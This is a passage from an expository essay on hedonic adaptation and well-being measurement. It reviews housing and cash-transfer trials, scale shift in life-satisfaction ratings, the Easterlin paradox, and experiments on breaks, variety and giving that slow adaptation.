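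People may have adapted slowly for 16 months and then quickly for the next eight, which would be the reverse of the pattern after most life events. Chance is a simpler explanation. If all the winners were satisfied on the day they moved in, and the gain had a half-life of 13 months, it would fall from 20 points at 16 months to 13 at 24. That drop of 7 points is within the margin of error of the trial's estimate, which was 12 points, plus or minus about 10. The trial is therefore compatible with a half-life of around a year, but also with a gain that levels off and lasts, and two points in time are too few to choose between them.

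### Whether the families adapted

TECHO used a lottery to decide which families got a house, but not which settlements it built in first. Galiani and colleagues checked that the two groups of settlements were alike before building began, and 27 per cent of people in each were satisfied with their quality of life. The researchers also looked for other reasons why the gain might have shrunk. Winners had much better floors, roofs and windows than losers, by about the same margin in both groups, and the houses had no detectable effect on income, the value of the families' assets or hours of work.

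One result from the first version of the paper by Galiani and colleagues fits less well. Winners had 0.27 more rooms than losers at 16 months, but 0.04 more at 24 months. The change is only weakly significant, and it does not appear in the revised paper's table on housing quality. If the change is real, the winners' material advantage shrank along with their gain in satisfaction.

The losers' satisfaction with their quality of life also rose, from about 27 to 53 per cent between the two interviews, without any help from TECHO. Nobody knows why, but the winners' gain could have shrunk because the losers were catching up. Galiani and colleagues report the losers' later satisfaction only for all the settlements combined, so it is unclear how much of the change came from each group.

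Another housing experiment shows that such gains can last much longer. In the 1990s the American programme Moving to Opportunity randomly offered poor families help to move to less poor neighbourhoods. Galiani and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Jens Ludwig and others, who found that people who had moved to a less poor neighbourhood through the offer were happier 10 to 15 years later. A drop of 13 percentage points in the neighbourhood's poverty rate improved their well-being about as much as a 60 per cent rise in income. People may adapt less to a safer neighbourhood than to a better house, though we can't tell from such a late result how large the gain was at first.

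### Cash in Kenyan villages, and the neighbours

The charity GiveDirectly sends money to poor households in Kenya and lets them spend it as they like. In an early trial, Haushofer and Shapiro (2013) varied at random whether the husband or the wife received the money, whether it came all at once or in nine monthly instalments, and whether the household got about $300 or $1,100. Haushofer (2019) values these sums at $404 and $1,525 after adjusting for local prices, and compares 503 families that received money with 432 that did not. Haushofer and Shapiro (2016) found that recipients were about 0.16 SD happier than non-recipients and 0.17 SD more satisfied with their lives, and that their stress was 0.26 SD lower.

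Some of the non-recipients lived in the same villages as recipients, so the trial also provides evidence of how the gifts affected neighbours. In 2015 Haushofer, Shapiro and a colleague reported that people became much less satisfied with their lives when others in their village received money. Opalo adds in *More on the apparently transient effects of unconditional cash transfers* that the neighbours' assets and spending also fell somewhat.

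If the neighbours become less satisfied, comparing recipients with them exaggerates the benefit of the gift. Suppose recipients gain 0.08 SD and their neighbours lose 0.07 SD. The gap is 0.15 SD, but only about half of it comes from the recipients' gain. If the neighbours later get over their disappointment, the gap roughly halves, and recipients seem to have adapted although their own satisfaction hasn't changed. The TECHO trial could have the same problem, because winners and losers lived side by side. Its researchers found no sign of frustration among the losers, whose satisfaction never fell, but their satisfaction might have risen further if nobody nearby had won a house.

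Haushofer and Shapiro returned to the Kenyan villages about three years after the programme began. Compared with families in villages that had received nothing, recipients still owned more, but the researchers could not detect any gain in their psychological well-being. Recipients did still look better off than their own neighbours. The Center for Global Development's *Cash Transfers Cure Poverty. Side-Effects Vary. Symptoms May Return When Treatment Stops* (2018) describes the argument that followed over whether the money had any lasting benefit and whether it had harmed the people who got none. GiveWell (2018), which recommends charities to donors, expected to lower its estimate of what cash achieves but probably to keep recommending GiveDirectly.

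A later and much larger trial makes the harm to neighbours look less likely, at least materially. In *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers in Kenya*, Haushofer, Miguel and colleagues (2018) explain that GiveDirectly paid about $1,000 to every poor household in villages the researchers had chosen at random. According to Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on General Welfare in Kenya*, the trial covered 653 villages, and people who received nothing also consumed considerably more, probably because recipients spent their money locally.

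People who consume more may still feel poorer than their neighbours. *Does money buy happiness?* examines a cash programme in Zambia that made women happier. How poor they felt compared with other households explained more of the gain than how much their own household consumed. But happier people may view their own standing more favourably, so this is at best suggestive evidence that such comparisons matter.

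### Whether the benefit outlasts the money

*A systematic review and meta-analysis of the impact of cash transfers* (McGuire, Kaiser and Bach-Mortensen, 2022) pooled 45 studies of 116,999 people in low- and middle-income countries. After two years on average, people who had received cash had slightly better well-being and mental health than people who had not. Transfers that were larger, either in dollars or relative to people's earlier income, had larger effects. An earlier version of the analysis put the average effect at 0.10 SD and found that it shrank by about 0.02 SD a year. At that pace, half of the average effect would remain four and a half years after people first received money.

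That decline is much slower than the one in the TECHO trial, but the comparison is rough. Some programmes were still paying when researchers asked about well-being, so recipients had a new reason to be pleased every month. In others the payments had ended, and a smaller effect might mean only that people had spent the money. The estimate of the yearly decline also comes mostly from comparing different programmes, and those with long follow-ups may be unusual in other ways.

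A trial in Rwanda is more informative because researchers followed the same poor, underemployed young people and also recorded what they owned. The trial compared cash with a job-training course and with no help. In the first results, reported in *Using Household Grants to Benchmark the Cost Effectiveness of a USAID Workforce Readiness Program* (2020), cash raised well-being more than twice as much as training did, and most groups that received cash had more than doubled their wealth. McIntosh and Zeitlin (2022), in *Youth Employment and Productivity*, found that after three and a half years cash recipients still had more savings, livestock and equipment, and still reported higher well-being.

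The Rwandan result is evidence against rapid and complete adaptation, at least while people still have much of what the money bought. GiveDirectly says that recipients in its large Kenyan trial were still spending about 12 per cent more than similar households up to seven years later. The charity has an interest in the result, and higher spending does not necessarily mean greater well-being, but a gift that people invest can evidently improve their circumstances for years.

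Well-being can rise at first as payments continue. *Can Digital Aid Deliver During Humanitarian Crises?* (2023) describes a trial among extremely poor households headed by women in Afghanistan after the Taliban took power. Recipients rated their lives 1.96 points higher than the control group did on a scale from 1 to 10. The programme's effects were 40 to 100 per cent larger after three or four payments than after one or two. The payments were only weeks apart, which left little time for adaptation. But the fourth payment may also matter as much as the first to people who don't have enough to eat.

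### $10,000 gifts in seven countries

*Wealth redistribution promotes happiness* (Dwyer and Dunn, 2022) describes an experiment in which two anonymous donors gave 200 people in seven countries $10,000 each, while a control group received nothing. Recipients had three months to spend the money, and they rated their happiness during that time and again three months later, according to Newser's *Unusual Experiment Suggests Money Can Buy Happiness* (2022). At the last rating, they were still happier than the control group.

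The gift increased happiness much more among poorer recipients. According to Basic Income Today's *Small study suggests money can buy happiness*, recipients in Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya gained three times as much happiness as those in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States. People who earned $10,000 a year gained twice as much happiness as those who earned $100,000. Above a household income of about $123,000, the gift made no detectable difference.

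The trial shows that a large gift can keep people happier for six months, but that is a short test of lasting happiness. The money's benefits also didn't always end when people spent it. Dwyer told reporters that some people had paid off part of their mortgage, which would lower their bills for years.

### $1,000 a month in the United States

The research group OpenResearch paid 1,000 people $1,000 a month for three years, from November 2020 to October 2023. A control group of 2,000 received $50 a month, mainly to keep them answering the surveys. The 19th (2024) reports that the participants were aged 21 to 40, lived in Illinois and Texas, and had average household incomes of about $30,000. The first group received $11,400 a year more than the control group, or about 38 per cent of the average household's income. The researchers surveyed participants every month and every year, and 97 per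 cent responded on average. Sam Altman and his company OpenAI contributed more than $24 million to the project, though the group works independently of them.

Miller, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *Does Income Affect Health?*, found that the payments improved mental health in the first year but not afterwards. By the second year, their estimates ruled out even very small improvements. The paper's revised abstract describes the early improvements in stress and food security as large but short-lived.

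Recipients got $1,000 every month for three years, so the benefit can't have faded because they ran out of money. It had disappeared by the second year, so disappointment about the programme ending can't explain the loss either. Inflation reduced the value of the payments, but only to about $850 in 2020 prices by the last month.

The result for food security casts doubt on adaptation, the seemingly natural explanation. Surveys measure food security by asking whether people have run short of food or had to skip meals, and getting used to having enough food wouldn't make people run short again. If the improvement in food security was short-lived, recipients had lost part of their material advantage over the control group, and some of their stress may have returned for that reason. The advantage may have shrunk because recipients took on higher rent or other commitments, or because the control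 group recovered from a bad year.

The pandemic was at its worst in the United States during the trial's first winter. Both groups went through it, so it can't by itself explain a difference between them. But it could have made the money more valuable at first, when many people had lost work and an extra $1,000 would have prevented hardship. That benefit would fade as the economy recovered, even if no one adapted.

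A smaller trial in Stockton, California, gave 131 people $500 a month from February 2019 to January 2021 and compared them with 200 people who did not receive the money. In *Impact of Guaranteed Income on Health, Finances, and Agency*, West and Castro (2023) found that recipients reported less mental distress than the control group. But the first year fell almost entirely before the pandemic and most of the second fell within it, so either adaptation or the crisis could explain any change in the effect between the two years. West and Castro also questioned people six months after the payments ended, when losing the income could also have affected their mood.

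*Improvements in stress and sleep following 24-months of Guaranteed Income* (2026) reports that recipients in a trial among Black women in Georgia slept better and had less mental distress than the comparison group after both 12 and 24 months. This weakens the case that such benefits generally last only a year, though the OpenResearch trial, with 3,000 participants, is still stronger evidence.

A trial in Kenya could show how much expectations about future income affect happiness. GiveDirectly is paying a basic income for 12 years in some villages and for two years in others. Innovations for Poverty Action points out that during the first two years, both groups receive the same amount and differ only in what they expect later. If people on the two-year plan were less happy during that time, the likely reason would be worry about losing the money. A third group gets about $500 per adult all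 at once, so researchers can also compare a lump sum with a steady income.

### Relief from deprivation or added comfort

Frederick and Loewenstein suggested that people may not adapt to changes in basic necessities, and Veenhoven had made a similar argument about innate needs. If they are right, giving food to hungry people should bring more lasting happiness than giving luxuries to people who are already comfortable.

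The trials show fairly clearly that the same help does more for people in greater need. Dwyer and Dunn's experiment is the best evidence, because people with very different incomes received the same sum. Romero et al. (2021) pooled many trials of economic help and found a similar difference. The average effect on psychological well-being was 0.115 SD in poorer countries and 0.067 SD in rich ones. The gap is partly due to programmes in poorer countries more often giving people cash or assets outright.

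But a larger gain may fade just as quickly as a smaller one. To show that relief lasts longer, researchers would have to compare what share of their gain poor and better-off people keep after the same time. Galiani and colleagues came closest when they compared TECHO winners above and below the median income in their settlement. The better-off winners kept 5 points more of their gain, with a margin of error of about 20 points. The trial therefore could not have detected even a large difference, and nearly everyone in it was very poor.

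Comparisons between studies don't settle the matter either, because the studies differ in what people received, what researchers asked and how long they waited. Extremely poor families lost about half of their gain from a new house within eight months, while comfortable Swedes showed no sign of losing their much smaller gain in life satisfaction more than a decade after a lottery win. Other results point the opposite way. Galiani and colleagues cite a German study in which people who moved to a better home were still more satisfied with their housing five years later, but no more satisfied with their lives. The Rwandan recipients kept their higher well-being for three and a half years, while OpenResearch's American recipients lost their mental-health gain after one year.

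The TECHO houses also relieved only part of the families' deprivation. They kept out the rain, but the families had no more income than before, and many lacked clean water, sanitation or electricity. When people's most pressing problem goes away, they may start to mind the next one more, so their satisfaction could fall back even if they never took the dry floor for granted. To show whether relief from deprivation lasts, a trial would have to remove all of people's serious hardships at once and then follow them for many years, and none of these trials did that. Some of the winners may also have felt as good as ever about their homes but come to expect more of a house before calling themselves satisfied with it.

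## Whether feelings fade or people rate them differently

A family that rates its new house lower after a year may enjoy it less, or may enjoy it just as much but rate it more strictly. The second case is a scale shift, in which the same rating comes to stand for a different level of enjoyment. Nearly all the evidence on adaptation consists of ratings, so scale shifts could account for some of the fading researchers have measured.

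### One set of answers, two explanations

Suppose a woman rates her life 6 out of 10 in a cramped flat, 8 soon after moving to a better one, and 6 again five years later. Two different histories of her actual satisfaction would produce these answers. The table shows both on the scale she used before the move.

| Time | Her answer | Actual satisfaction if she adapted | Actual satisfaction if her scale shifted | What 0 and 10 stand for if her scale shifted |
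|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the move | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 and 10 |
| Soon after | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 and 10 |
| Five years later | 6 | 6 | 8 | 2 and 12 |

If she adapted, the move did her no lasting good. If her scale shifted, she is as satisfied as she was in the first weeks, but she now rates that satisfaction a 6 instead of an 8 because she has a higher idea of how good a life can be.

Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, describe scale shift with a formula:

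answer = (actual satisfaction − k) / d

Here k is how far the bottom of the scale has risen and d is the factor by which the scale has stretched. In the table, k is 2 and d is 1. The woman would also answer 6 if the bottom stayed at 0 and the scale stretched by a third, so that a 10 stood for 13.3. According to Prati and Senik, nobody has yet conclusively separated scale shift from adaptation, and both may well happen at once.

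The distinction is clearest for felt happiness. Whether an evening at home is as pleasant as it used to be doesn't depend on the number the woman gives it. The distinction is less clear for life satisfaction, because if her standard rises, she may really be less satisfied with an equally pleasant life. It is then hard to separate stricter judgement of her life from stricter use of the numbers.

### Asking people to remember

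One way to look for a scale shift is to ask the woman, five years after the move, how satisfied she was before it. If her whole scale has moved up by 2 points, she will now rate that earlier satisfaction a 4, though she rated it a 6 at the time. If she adapted and remembers correctly, she will still rate it a 6.

Kaiser (2022), in *Using memories to assess the intrapersonal comparability of wellbeing reports*, applied this idea to a British panel survey that asked people whether they were more satisfied with life than a year earlier, less satisfied or about the same. He found that people usually rate their satisfaction more strictly when something raises it and more leniently when something lowers it. Surveys would then understate the effects of both good and bad events. Unemployment and the death of a partner seemed to change people's use of the scale the most, so some of the recovery that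 panel surveys find among widows and widowers may reflect more lenient rating.

Scale shift could also explain why the accident victims in the 1978 study remembered their past as so happy. They may have been idealising it, as the researchers thought, or they may have rated an ordinary past highly because their scale now included much worse lives.

Prati and Senik estimated how much people's use of the scale shifts from a question that asks them to rate their past satisfaction on the same scale as the present. People tend to rate the past lower than they rated it at the time. In 1959, Americans rated their lives 6.58 on average, but in 1964 a new sample rated their lives as of five years earlier at 5.92.

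Faulty memory could produce the same gap. Medical Xpress (2022) describes an earlier study in which the two economists compared how satisfied people remembered being with how satisfied they had said they were. In one survey, only about half of people correctly recalled whether they had become more or less satisfied since the previous year, and their mistakes seemed to depend on how satisfied they were when asked.

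To estimate the error, Prati and Senik questioned about 1,600 Americans twice, two weeks apart, assuming that people's rating scales change little in that time. People underrated their earlier satisfaction by 0.12 points on average, and Prati and Senik subtracted this from the longer-term gaps. They then compared corrected and uncorrected effects of life events in German data from the 1980s. An asterisk marks an effect that is not statistically significant.

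| Event in the past year | Ratings given at the time | Corrected, if the scale stretches | Corrected, if the whole scale moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marriage | +0.21 | +0.62 | +0.39 |
| Birth of a child | −0.15 | +0.20 | +0.05* |
| Becoming unemployed | −0.84 | −0.50 | −0.74 |
| Leaving unemployment | +0.92 | +1.92 | +1.04 |
| Death of a partner | −0.60 | −0.04* | −0.80 |

The result for childbirth suggests that new parents may become more satisfied and also rate their lives more strictly. But the correction reduces the estimated harm of becoming unemployed, while Kaiser's results imply that the estimate should increase. Two methods based on memory should agree more closely if they measure the same thing. The estimates for bereavement depend almost entirely on which kind of shift the researchers assume, though only 70 people in the data had lost a partner.

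Prati and Senik also report that their corrected measure is a better guide to whether people feel their lives have improved. In a British sample, it correlated at 0.53 to 0.60 with people's answers to that question, compared with 0.34 for the change in ordinary ratings. This is weaker support than it seems, because the corrected change is essentially today's rating minus the remembered one, and people gave both in the same interview as their answer about improvement. Someone who was in a good mood that day, or wanted to be consistent, would give matching answers.

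People also may not remember their feelings at all. Easterlin, the economist discussed earlier, suggested that they remember their circumstances and judge them by their current standards. The woman would think of the cramped flat, imagine living there now and answer 4, even if she had adapted completely and had been just as content there as she is now. She would also answer 4 if her scale had shifted. Memory tests can therefore show that people's standards have changed, but not whether the change affected their satisfaction or only their ratings.

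People say their standards change. In the American survey, 42 per cent thought their idea of the best possible life had risen over the past five years, 20 per cent thought it had fallen, and 38 per cent noticed no change. More people thought their idea of the worst possible life had become worse (32 per cent) than better (18 per cent). These answers fit a scale that stretches at both ends better than one that moves up as a whole.

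### Fictional lives and simpler questions

Researchers can also use anchoring vignettes, in which everyone rates the same fictional person. They might describe a healthy woman with a steady job and few friends, then ask how satisfied she is with her life. Suppose two people both rate their own lives 7, but the first gives the woman 5 and the second gives her 7. The first person seems to rate more strictly, and is probably the more satisfied of the two.

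*Do Danes and Italians rate life satisfaction in the same way?* used such vignettes with older people in ten European countries and found that differences in how people use the scale explain much of the raw difference in satisfaction. To detect a shift over time rather than a difference between people, researchers would have to ask the same people about the same fictional lives before and after their own lives changed. Even then, someone whose aspirations had risen might apply them to the fictional woman and rate her lower, even if the numbers on the scale still meant the same thing to them.

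A study of migrants shows that people can start using a rating scale differently when the thing they are rating has clearly improved. In 2015 the economist Steven Stillman and his colleagues compared Tongans who had won a visa lottery and moved to New Zealand with applicants who had lost. The migrants earned considerably more. Yet on a ladder running from the poorest people to the richest, they placed themselves no higher than the losers did, even though they said they stood 0.75 rungs higher than they had in Tonga. Getting used to a higher income doesn't reduce it, so adaptation can't explain these answers. The migrants were probably now comparing themselves with New Zealanders. But the question asked about rich and poor people, which invites such comparisons more than a question about enjoyment would.

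Some measures leave less room for interpretation. The Gallup World Poll asks people to say yes or no to whether they felt worried, sad or angry during a lot of the previous day. What people mean by "a lot of the day" could still change, but probably less than what they mean by a 7 on a rating scale. Diagnoses and behaviour depend even less on how people interpret a scale. Reported life satisfaction held steady in many countries during 2020, but this evidently didn't prove that people were unharmed. According to research that Prati and Senik cite, major anxiety and depressive disorders became about 25 per cent more common worldwide that year.

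### Whether anyone can average these numbers

Mark Fabian of the University of Warwick argues that scale shifts undermine using life satisfaction to choose policies. A cost-benefit analysis adds up points on the scale, so a point must mean the same thing for everyone at all times. Fabian also thinks people rate their lives more strictly as they approach the top of the scale. Someone who rates their life 8 and expects it to improve may keep answering 8 for years, because a 10 would leave no room for anything better.

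Fabian, Kaiser and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence against the simple validity of life satisfaction scales*, used long interviews to explore how people arrive at their answers. They tested three standard assumptions: that the steps on the scale are equal, that different people use it in the same way, and that each person's use of it stays the same over time. They concluded that researchers can't take these assumptions for granted.

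Plant (2020), in *A Happy Possibility About Happiness (And Other Subjective) Scales*, is more optimistic. He assumes that people want others to understand them, so anyone who suspects that their 6 means something different from everyone else's has a reason to use the scale as they expect others to. Two strangers face the same problem if they have to meet in New York but can't talk beforehand. When the economist Thomas Schelling gave his students that problem, they most often chose Grand Central Station at noon. Plant suggests that people also settle on an obvious solution for happiness scales, in which 0 and 10 are the lowest and highest levels that occur in practice and the steps between them are equal.

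Some evidence suggests that people space the labels on a scale equally. Prati and Senik describe a 1988 experiment in which people matched ages to five labels from "young" to "old". The participants divided the lifespan into five equal periods of 15 years, although nobody had told them to.

Plant's theory works better for people answering at the same time than for those answering decades apart. If "in practice" means the lives people see around them, the top of the scale will rise as those lives improve. Everyone could then agree on what a 10 means in any one year, even if its meaning changed from one generation to the next.

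The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang raised a more basic objection in 2019. They argued that people's answers show the order of their feelings but not the distances between them. Suppose everyone in one town is "fairly happy", while in another town half the people are "not happy" and half are "very happy". Which town has the higher average depends on the numbers given to the answers, even when those numbers keep the answers in order. If "not happy", "fairly happy" and "very happy" count as 1, 2 and 3, both towns average 2. If they count as 1, 2 and 5, the second town's average rises to 3, and if they count as −3, 2 and 3, it falls to 0, while the first town's average stays at 2.

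Bond and Lang add that each answer covers a range of feelings. Even if people in one town give higher answers than people in another across the whole scale, their true average happiness could be lower, because a few people in the other town might be far happier than the top answer shows. Bond and Lang conclude that different assumptions about the feelings behind the answers could reverse many well-known findings.

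*Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025) examines how unevenly people would have to space the steps of the scale to reverse published results. No uneven spacing can reverse the positive effect of income or the negative effect of unemployment in the studies it covers. The finding that people who compare their income with colleagues' are less satisfied can be reversed, but only with a large departure from equal steps (a "reversal cost" of 0.715). Among estimated differences in satisfaction between American states, 44 per cent can be reversed, some with a reversal cost of only 0.010.

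Bond and Lang are right that the order of answers alone can't determine an average, but the major findings hold if people treat the steps on the scale as roughly equal. That does little to address scale shift, though. In the example of the woman who moved, her scale shifted by 2 points even though its steps stayed equal.

### The Easterlin paradox

In 1974 Easterlin pointed out that richer Americans were happier than poorer ones, yet Americans as a whole had not become happier as the country grew richer. The Easterlin paradox is that income and happiness are clearly linked at any one time but have little or no link over the long run.

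Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers challenged the Easterlin paradox in 2008 with data from many more countries. They found that satisfaction rises with income about as steeply across countries as within them, and that it has generally risen over time where incomes have grown. Japan had been a prominent example of growth without happiness, but its survey questions had changed over the years, which hid an improvement. They accepted that Americans had not become happier.

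Easterlin and four colleagues replied in 2010 that this evidence mixed up short and long periods. Satisfaction follows income for a few years at a time, falling in a recession and rising in the recovery. But they found no tendency for satisfaction to rise faster over ten years or more in countries whose incomes grew faster. Prati and Senik report that recent Gallup data show a flat trend in most rich countries and in India and Bangladesh, but not in China or in Central and Eastern Europe. The paradox therefore holds in some countries, including the United States, but not in all.

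Easterlin explained the flat trend in satisfaction through adaptation, with aspirations rising as fast as incomes. If so, income growth could still benefit people, because their satisfaction would drop if the growth stopped, as it does in the simple model of a moving reference level.

Social comparison would also keep average reported satisfaction flat, since nobody becomes richer relative to their neighbours when all incomes rise together. With scale shift, people do become more satisfied, but their idea of the best possible life improves too, so they keep giving the same answer.

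Prati and Senik calculated how American satisfaction would have changed if scale shift were the whole explanation. They combined surveys from 1959 to 2008 that asked people to rate their current lives and their lives five years earlier on a ladder from the worst possible life to the best. If the scale stretched, the average American in 2008 would have scored 17.2 on the 1959 scale, about two and a half times the original level. If the whole scale moved up, satisfaction would have roughly doubled. Income per person almost tripled over the same period.

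These figures depend heavily on how accurately people remember their past satisfaction. If the scale moved as a whole, it rose by 5.57 points in nine five-year steps, or about 0.62 points a step. Prati and Senik assume that people's memory error is 0.12 points, as it was over two weeks. If people instead underrate their satisfaction of five years ago by 0.6 points, the largest error Prati and Senik tried, the rise shrinks to about 1.25 points. People might underrate the past because they believe life has been getting better, and two weeks is hardly long enough to form that belief. Prati and Senik found that errors in remembering income were similar after one year and two, but people can remember their income without any such belief.

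They think the flat line and the corrected one, which shows Americans becoming twice as satisfied, both rest on extreme assumptions, and they expect the truth to lie in between. That seems reasonable, though the range from no improvement to a doubling is very wide.

Ratings can also stay level while satisfaction falls. Ukrainians gave their lives about the same average rating in 2023, during the Russian invasion, as in 2018. But they remembered 2018 as much better, and with Prati and Senik's correction their satisfaction had fallen by almost two points. In France, 2020 was one of the happiest years on record by the ordinary ratings, but the corrected ratings showed a decline. If people rate their lives more leniently because the best life they can hope for has become worse, a population can seem to have adapted to a disaster when its people are still miserable because of it.

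### Falling ratings in rich countries

*International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026), the second chapter of the *World Happiness Report 2026*, compares people's average ratings of their lives in 2006–2010 and 2023–2025. Ratings fell significantly in 15 western industrial countries and rose significantly in only four (Portugal, Iceland, Germany and Finland). Worldwide, ratings rose in 79 countries and fell in 41.

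Some of the largest falls were among young people. Average ratings among people under 25 dropped by 0.62 points in Australia, 0.72 in New Zealand, 0.96 in the United States and 1.14 in Canada. Ratings changed little among people born before 1981 in these countries. But in 85 of the 136 countries with data, under-25s were happier than before.

These falls don't show adaptation. Even complete adaptation to better conditions returns people to their old level, not below it. The figures also compare two generations rather than the same people over time, since most of the under-25s in the recent surveys were small children or not yet born in 2006.

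Scale shift is a possible explanation, since young people who constantly see glamorous lives online may imagine a higher standard for the best possible life. Seeing those lives could also make them truly less satisfied with their own. Answers to the yes-or-no questions suggest that at least part of the decline is real, because young people in the four countries have also become sadder relative to young people elsewhere. The chapter looks closely at social media, but Gallup says the report does not attribute the changes to any single factor.

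Other results in the chapter count against a strong hedonic treadmill for whole countries. Most of the 21 countries that gained a point or more are in Central and Eastern Europe. People in the former East Germany rated their lives 0.46 points lower than people in the west did in 2008–2010, and the gap has since disappeared. Country averages also range from 7.76 in Finland to 1.45 in Afghanistan. If people rated their lives only against the lives around them, these differences would surely be much smaller.

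### Reported satisfaction as a target

Someone who aims to raise reported satisfaction could choose the wrong improvements. Suppose one programme raises people's actual satisfaction by 1 point but also makes them rate themselves 0.5 points more strictly, while another raises actual satisfaction by 0.6 points and doesn't change how people use the scale. Reported satisfaction rises by 0.5 points under the first programme and 0.6 under the second, although the first does more good. *Scale norming undermines the use of life satisfaction for charity evaluation* makes this kind of objection to the Happier Lives Institute, a charity evaluator that relies on uncorrected life satisfaction scores. Plant, who defends the scales, is affiliated with the institute.

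Programmes are unlikely to all shift people's scales in proportion to their benefits, so comparing ratings may put the programmes in the wrong order as well as misstate the size of their effects. A move to a richer neighbourhood, for example, shows people how much better others live, while a cure for chronic pain may not. The lasting gain in life satisfaction reported by Swedish lottery winners may also understate their real gain, if wealth made them rate their lives more strictly.

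A planner or a machine could also raise the ratings by lowering people's standards instead of improving their lives, for instance by keeping them from learning how well others live. The French and Ukrainian results suggest that ratings don't always fall when lives get worse, so a planner who watched only the ratings might not notice the harm.

Prati and Senik recommend that surveys ask people how satisfied they are now, how satisfied they were a year ago and, at least once, how satisfied they were two weeks ago. The last question gives an estimate of memory error, which the researchers warn can differ between countries. In South Africa it was 0.44 points, more than three times the American figure. These questions cost little to add, and a planner could check the answers against people's daily emotions, health and choices. When all of these agree, it matters much less exactly what people mean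 by a rating of 7.

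## Experiments on slowing adaptation, and their use in recommender systems

A person who has grown used to a pleasure may enjoy it more after a break, or stay interested longer if it keeps changing. Psychologists have tested both ideas with massages, chocolate and good deeds. Engineers who build recommender systems, the software that picks the next song or video in an app, face a similar problem in setting how often to repeat something a person likes.

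### Breaks and abstinence

In 2008 the marketing researchers Leif Nelson and Tom Meyvis found that people rated a three-minute massage more highly, and would pay more to repeat it, if it had a 20-second break in the middle. Kupor, Reich and Shiv (2015) summarise the work as showing that interruptions improve pleasant experiences and worsen unpleasant ones. That makes sense if people adapt to both and a break undoes some of the adaptation.

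Nelson, Meyvis and Galak (2009), in *Enhancing the Television-Viewing Experience through Commercial Interruptions*, tested the effect of commercials, which most people regard as a nuisance. They showed 87 students an episode of the sitcom *Taxi*, either with or without its commercials. The students then rated their preference between *Taxi* and another sitcom, *Happy Days*, from −5 (definitely prefer *Happy Days*) to +5 (definitely prefer *Taxi*). Another 74 students only read a description of one version and predicted how viewers would answer.

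| Group | With commercials | Without commercials |
|---|---|---|
| Students who watched | +0.92 | −0.90 |
| Students who predicted | −1.86 | +0.35 |

The commercials raised viewers' ratings of the show by about 0.7 standard deviations, although other students expected them to spoil it. Dull commercials might make a programme look good by contrast, so the researchers showed 102 students a four-minute cartoon sword fight, half of them with a 30-second commercial that other students had liked at least as much as the cartoon. Those who saw the commercial still rated the cartoon higher, at 5.38 against 4.47 on a scale from 1 to 7. In later studies, breaks did not increase enjoyment for people who adapt slowly or for videos that people don't tire of, which supports the idea that breaks work by disrupting adaptation.

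People may avoid breaks partly because the show is more fun than the commercial at every moment. Someone who always chooses the most enjoyable next minute will never take a break, even if the break would make every later minute more enjoyable.

*Give It Up* (Quoidbach and Dunn, 2015) tested a much longer break. In the experiment, 55 students ate a piece of chocolate in the laboratory twice, a week apart. In between, 16 gave up chocolate, 18 received about two pounds of it and ate as much as they comfortably could, and 21 had no instructions. The table shows the results after the second piece. Savouring combines the students' own answers with an observer's rating of how much they seemed to enjoy the chocolate.

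| Group | Days with chocolate that week | Positive mood (1 to 5) | Savouring (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave it up | 0.2 | 3.07 | 5.08 |
| No instructions | 3.4 | 2.64 | 4.31 |
| Plentiful supply | 6.1 | 2.56 | 4.03 |

Giving up chocolate seems to have kept enjoyment from declining rather than increased it. Savouring fell by 0.75 to 0.85 points in the other two groups, and the small rise among the abstainers could be due to chance.

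The abstainers who came back may also have been unusual. Seven of the 23 students told to give up chocolate never returned, compared with two of the other 41. Quoidbach and Dunn found no significant differences between those who dropped out and those who stayed, but with so few people they could have detected only the largest ones. They also didn't measure how the students felt during the week without chocolate. The abstainers gave up about three days of chocolate for one piece they enjoyed more, so their total enjoyment may well have fallen.

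### Variety, appreciation and giving

People can't take a break from a new home or a marriage without giving up most of what makes it good. In their Hedonic Adaptation Prevention model, Sheldon and Lyubomirsky therefore look for ways to slow adaptation while the improvement continues. Fritz, Walsh and Lyubomirsky (2017) explain the model in *Staying Happier* with the example of a person who adopts a dog.

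The dog leads to pleasant events, such as games of fetch and conversations in the park, and the good feelings they produce raise the owner's happiness. This gain can fade as the events become rarer and less novel, or as the owner comes to expect them. Variety, such as new walks, keeps the events fresh. Appreciation keeps expectations from rising, because an owner who remembers life without the dog is less likely to take it for granted. Pleasant surprises should help too.

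Sheldon and Lyubomirsky tested the model in 2012 by questioning 481 students three times over three months about a recent positive change in their lives. The answers broadly fitted the model, and students who kept appreciating the change and finding variety in it kept more of the happiness they had gained. But the researchers did not assign students to appreciate the change, and people whose lives are going well probably find appreciation easier, so appreciation could be either a cause or a result of happiness.

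Sheldon, Julia Boehm and Lyubomirsky had better evidence on variety because they assigned some students to do varied kind acts for ten weeks and others to repeat the same ones. Fritz and colleagues report that well-being rose more in the varied group. Quoidbach and Dunn describe an experiment on appreciation in which the psychologist Jaime Kurtz led some students to feel that they had very little time left before graduation. Over two weeks, these students participated more in college life and became happier than students who felt they had plenty of time.

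The psychologist Ed O'Brien thinks people can slow adaptation without changing the experience itself. In *Bored?* (2026), he argues that people partly construct their boredom on the spot from how they think about an experience, a view he and Hong set out in a 2025 review. If so, thinking about the same experience differently could keep it enjoyable.

In one of his laboratory's experiments, participants got $25 and spent $5 a day for five days. Some bought themselves a small treat, such as a coffee from a particular café, and repeated it as exactly as they could. Others spent the money on someone else in the same way each day, many by putting it in a café's tip jar. Each evening, both groups rated their happiness from 1 to 7. Happiness faded more slowly among the givers. In a second experiment, people repeatedly played the same game, and their enjoyment lasted longer if their winnings went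 to a charity of their choice than if they kept the money.

The game experiment supports O'Brien's view more strongly, because only the destination of the money differed. In the spending experiment, giving may also have led to different events, such as a barista's thanks. Some givers may have felt they ought to say giving made them happy. That would raise their ratings but wouldn't obviously slow the decline.

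Another experiment tested whether people enjoy a familiar food more when they eat it in an unfamiliar way. People ate popcorn one piece at a time, either with their fingers or with chopsticks, which none of them had ever used for popcorn. After each of two rounds, they rated the popcorn itself on a scale from 1 to 9. The chopsticks group enjoyed it more in the first round but not in the second.

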